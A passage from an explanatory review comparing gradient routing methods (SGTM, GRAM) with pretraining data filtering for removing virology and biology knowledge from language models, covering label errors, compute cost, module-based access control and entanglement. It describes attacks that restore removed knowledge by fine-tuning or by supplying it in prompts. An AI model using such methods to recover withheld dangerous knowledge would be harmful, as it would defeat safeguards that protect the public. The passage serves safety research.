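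Rathi and Radford also answer Cloud's argument by arguing that labels can be easy to produce. They used a larger model's internal features to label a sample of tokens, then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on them, using a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. Classifiers trained only on labels for whole sentences or documents were almost as useful for filtering tokens. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's output could also become better than that classifier, while document classifiers could not.

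Their results partly support Cloud on imperfect labels. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it removes almost everything medical along with a lot of harmless text. With enough scale, a model can relearn the harmless subjects from what remains. In models of up to 521 million parameters, lowering the threshold brought results closer to the ideal as the models grew, but it also lowered performance in all areas.

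Rathi and Radford also found that filtering with the 11% classifier became more effective as models grew, which is evidence against Shilov and colleagues' worry that larger models will learn more from the documents a filter misses. But they think the trend could reverse in much larger models. They also note that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and that a developer training the most capable model yet wouldn't have a more capable model to do the labeling. They suggest that gradient routing might let such a developer manage with a few weak labels. They thank Cloud for feedback on the paper.

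Localization has beaten document filters when labels are missing. But none of the gradient routing papers includes token-level filtering as a baseline, so nobody knows whether localization would beat the best filter available in 2026.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, and the tree, Spanish and GRAM experiments removed labels at random. But real classifiers' mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a classifier trained mostly on journal articles might catch nearly every virology paper but miss laboratory protocols posted on forums.

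The pattern of labeling errors affects which knowledge gets past a filter, but the model learns fully from every missed document. With localization, leakage could rise from about 0.7% in the Spanish test toward filtering's 100% if the missed documents have little in common with the labeled ones. Localization would then still reduce general performance but have little benefit over filtering.

Two experiments come closer to realistic labeling errors. The 2024 virology test routed only 20 words, but Cloud and colleagues did not compare it with filtering. The Wikipedia test used a real classifier, which missed some biology inside articles on other subjects. However, Shilov and colleagues measured forgetting on articles that the same classifier had labeled as biology. High loss on those articles does not show whether the model also forgot biology that appeared only in the articles the classifier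 missed.

A direct test would label only one kind of dangerous document, such as journal articles, and leave others, such as forum posts, unlabeled. It would then measure how well the ablated model answers questions about the material in the posts.

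## What does localization cost, and when is filtering the better choice?

An alignment tax is the performance or computing power that a developer gives up for a safety property. In *Gradient Routing*, the forum post that announced the method, Cloud's team acknowledged that it had such a tax, noting in a figure caption that its retain loss was higher than filtering's. They also wrote that if the agenda fails, the most likely reason is a tax too high to compete with ordinary training. The tax could be that high because the structure developers want is unnatural for a neural network, or because gradient routing is a poor way to produce it.

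In a December 2024 comment under the post, Cloud gave "say, 40%" odds that some small change in configuration would make localization much more stable and lower the tax, both before and after ablation. He saw no point in scaling up without such a change, but expected scaling to take relatively little effort once it was found, because larger models would need no more tuning than usual. As one option, the team was considering masking the gradients of parameters instead of activations. He added that a convincing test might need a larger model, more data and a smaller share of forget data.

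### How far has the tax fallen?

SGTM masks parameter gradients, and Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia to measure how much this helped. A model trained with the 2024 style of masking finished with about the loss that their weakly filtered model had reached 20% of the way through training, so by that measure the older masking wasted about four-fifths of the compute. SGTM did as well on general topics as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. The paper gives this penalty as 5% in some places and 6% in others, even within the appendix that derives it. The team calculated it from the final loss, so it reflects how much less the model learned and excludes any extra time the masking takes to run.

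On general topics, SGTM did as well as an ordinary model with 5% less compute, while the weakly filtered model did as well as one with 10% more. In compute terms, SGTM was therefore about 14% behind the weakly filtered model (95 divided by 110 is 0.86).

Cloud had also hoped for a lower tax before ablation, when trusted people should still be able to use the model's dangerous knowledge. But under SGTM's standard settings, the model before ablation was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser masking and a larger designated region raised that figure to 70%, with almost no loss on other topics, but made removal weaker. After ablation, the biology figure was 12%, compared with 1% under the standard settings and 5% for the weak filter.

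### One training run instead of five

Roland and colleagues came closer to the realistic test that Cloud had described. Their main experiment used the same kinds of text as their test with missing labels, but every document had a correct label. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion general tokens, plus about 40 million tokens from each of the four special domains, which together were 1% the size of the general data.

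The team reports its results as a "compute ratio", which converts a loss into an amount of training. They measured an ordinary model's loss in each domain about 100 times during training and fitted a curve to the measurements:

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here L is the loss after s training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted to each domain. Solving for s gives the number of steps the ordinary model takes to reach a given loss. The compute ratio is the number of steps it takes to reach the tested model's loss, divided by the number it takes to reach its own final loss. For example, if the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its virology loss falls to 2.8 at step 6,000, a model that finishes with a virology loss of 2.8 has a compute ratio of 0.6. Because loss falls more slowly as training goes on, a small difference in final loss can mean a large difference in compute ratio.

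For comparison, the team trained five filtered models, one without any of the four domains and four that each kept a single domain. One GRAM run produced a counterpart to each, with one module or none switched on. GRAM's general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's, and removing a module reduced its knowledge of that domain about as much as filtering did. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98.

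The team reported exact averages for a smaller version of the experiment, in which 26-million-parameter models were trained on children's stories and four story topics could be removed. Their table of results includes MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the data it is meant to forget.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
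|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was within 0.02 of filtering in every column. The ratios for removed topics are high because most of each story is ordinary English.

Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three domains. As the models grew, the compute ratio for the removed domains fell about equally for GRAM, LoRA and filtering. The team suspects this is because a small model learns mostly general language from a specialist paper, and could learn that from other text, while a large model learns more of the specialist content. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models are still better at the removed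 subjects in absolute terms.

The trend is least certain at the largest sizes, because the team trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. They also changed part of the training procedure at 5 billion. To save memory, developers often split a large batch into pieces and add up the gradients before each update. At smaller sizes, all the pieces in a GRAM update came from the same kind of data. This held back the modules' learning, so the team repeated the dangerous text more often to compensate. At 5 billion, they combined pieces from different kinds of data in each update but kept the extra repetition, and GRAM learned more virology than they intended.

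This training detail can matter a lot. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, mixing the pieces raised the compute ratio on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 for GRAM and from 0.76 to 1.00 for an ordinary model. Cloud's hope for a more efficient method has largely come true at these sizes, but his hope that scaling would need no unusual tuning has less support.

### Access control

Removable modules let a developer give different users different knowledge. For example, a vetted biosecurity laboratory could use the model with its virology module on, while everyone else uses it with the module off. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and with filtering alone, each combination would need its own training run. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* extends the calculation to 16 categories of dangerous knowledge, which would need 65,536 filtered models.

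These totals overstate the practical saving, since a developer would probably offer only a few combinations. Roland and colleagues reported results for only six of the 16, the five described above and the one with every module on. With every module on, GRAM predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone, although it had never trained on labeled data with all its modules active. In another test on children's stories, they increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, and performance on general stories and kept topics held steady. Removal became somewhat weaker, which the team expected because they had divided a fixed amount of text among more topics.

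A developer can get similar access control by training one filtered model and attaching removable LoRA add-ons to it. In the team's comparison, this took no more compute than a single ordinary training run, and it did about as well as GRAM in the main 800-million-parameter test. GRAM's fivefold saving in compute is relative to training five filtered models from scratch, and LoRA offers the same saving.

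LoRA did worse when the team combined add-ons, and its performance fell in every domain when all four were active. The team also suspects that their setup favored LoRA, because the dangerous domains contained little text and LoRA may lack the capacity to learn from much more. In an earlier conference abstract, Roland and colleagues reported that a version of the method tested up to 2 billion parameters preserved capabilities better than LoRA. By July 2026, the team described the two in their paper as comparable in the main test.

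A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team has suggested an even simpler arrangement. The developer would train one filtered model for nearly all users, then continue training a copy on the removed data for registered specialists. Roland and colleagues tested something similar, fine-tuning a full copy for each domain, and got performance close to GRAM's. But the developer has to run a separate model for each group of users, which is inefficient if some groups are small.

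### Can someone put the knowledge back?

Shilov and colleagues also tested RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its internal activity on the forget data. When they retrained their Wikipedia models on biology, RMU's protection failed much sooner than that of SGTM or either filter.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| SGTM | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
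| Weak filter | 85 million |
| RMU | 13 million |

The original dataset had about 137 million tokens of biology articles (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Restoring the SGTM model's biology knowledge therefore took about two-thirds that much text, compared with about a tenth for RMU.

When the team compared models matched on general performance, SGTM's small lead over the weak filter disappeared, and it led the strict filter for only about the first 100 steps. Localization seems to resist retraining about as well as filtering does, and much better than unlearning after training.

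Roland and colleagues found the same pattern with a weaker attack. They fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter models on about half a million tokens from each removed domain, or 1.3% of what the ordinary model had seen. GRAM, LoRA and filtering all held up well, but MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The team expects that even filtered models would recover some of the knowledge if fine-tuned on much more data. They used the same amount of fine-tuning text at every model size, so the attack was relatively weaker on larger models. This is at least part of the reason larger models appeared more resistant.

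Neither method prevents a user from putting the missing knowledge into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found this weakness in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share it, though they did not test this. In *Selective Modularity*, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler consider the related objection that a highly capable model could work out what it needs while answering. They accept that it may, but reply that a model forced to do so will be less effective at causing harm and easier to monitor. The point about monitoring holds for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but gives little reassurance about one that anyone can download and use in private.

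### Knowledge that is hard to separate

Entanglement limits both localization and filtering. The agenda illustrates this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. When the team trained one only on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, its compressed code could also be used to reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 accurately. The curves and strokes that make up a 3 are also useful for an 8, so filtering out every 8 does not remove the ability to represent one.

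Gradient routing separated the two groups of digits by sending one group to each half of the code, but Cloud and colleagues had to add a strong penalty on the code's activity to keep the halves specialized. In his December 2024 comment, Cloud called this goal "highly unnatural" and said he did not expect larger models to make it easier.

Virology overlaps with the rest of biology, so someone who understands genetics and molecular biology can follow both a biology textbook and much of a virology paper. Removing that shared knowledge makes a model worse at general biology, but a model that keeps it can still work out some of the virology. In the Wikipedia experiment, even the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, made the model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment, and SGTM did more damage there. Roland and colleagues write that clean separation may be impossible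 by any method when capabilities overlap this much.

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse at Anthropic, has described the same problem with filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only directly relevant text had a fairly small effect, and Wei thought a filter broad enough to have a larger effect would probably make models much less useful for science. The *Deep Ignorance* team member quoted above replied that Wei had left out details needed to judge the result, such as how thorough the filters were. In that team's work, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

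*Selective Modularity* proposes that localization could work better than filtering when knowledge is spread too widely to label. Its example is a physics research assistant that knows nothing about human society. Almost every kind of text contains some information about people, so a filter would have to discard an enormous amount of data. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler hypothesize that a developer could instead route a few central concepts about humanity to one region of the model and rely on absorption to draw in much of the rest. The model could then learn from most of the data, and deleting that region might still seriously limit its ability to reason about people.

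Nobody has tested this. In the closest experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words and found that the effect extended to other words in virology papers. But virology has its own vocabulary and appears in a small share of documents. A model uses knowledge of people to predict text on almost every subject, so the rest of the network would have many chances to learn it, and deleting it could damage performance everywhere. According to the agenda, entanglement limits how far developers can separate capabilities, and this proposal depends on absorption working for some of the most entangled knowledge in a model.

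### When filtering is the better choice

Jack Sanderson, who said in a reply to Nardo's essay that leading labs would choose by performance, thought filtering would be the better choice if the labels were good. As labels become complete, localization loses its advantage in removing knowledge, so the developer can pick the method that preserves more performance. Sanderson based his view on the 2024 results, and noted that the difference in performance was small and came from a very small model.

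The later results narrow that difference but don't reverse it. With complete labels, GRAM removed about as much knowledge as filtering did and was no better on general text. For a developer who needs only one model and has good labels for a narrow subject, filtering gives the same protection with much simpler training. Open-weight releases often fit this description, since everyone gets the same model. Localization is more attractive when the developer wants several versions of a model, or when many dangerous documents are unlabeled.

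A commenter on the 2024 post, shash42, doubted that leading developers would accept any method that changes the whole of training. The commenter thought earlier modular networks never caught on because a single combined model can share its parameters optimally. A later experiment supports this view of older designs. When Roland and colleagues trained DEMix, which has no large shared core, on a set of children's stories, it reached a compute ratio of only 0.25 on general stories. GRAM reached 0.94 on the same data. GRAM avoids most of the problem because its shared core is nearly as large as an ordinary model's MLP blocks, and its modules are small additions to that core.

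A reviewer of the post on LessWrong was unsure whether techniques like gradient routing could ever bring the penalty below tenfold, but called the work valuable and would not be shocked if methods that build on it became essential to AI safety by 2030. The penalties measured since then are far below tenfold, but they come from models of at most 5 billion parameters.

Several obstacles remain before a developer could rely on localization in a product. The SGTM and GRAM results are both based on prediction loss. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small to get meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, so no localization result is comparable to the question-answering scores in *Deep Ignorance*. Both teams also used simpler architectures than the mixture-of-experts designs common in modern models, which process each token with only part of the network.

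The GRAM models also never went through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training updates the model again, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between the modules and the core. They also warn that putting GRAM into production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not applied the research to its production models.
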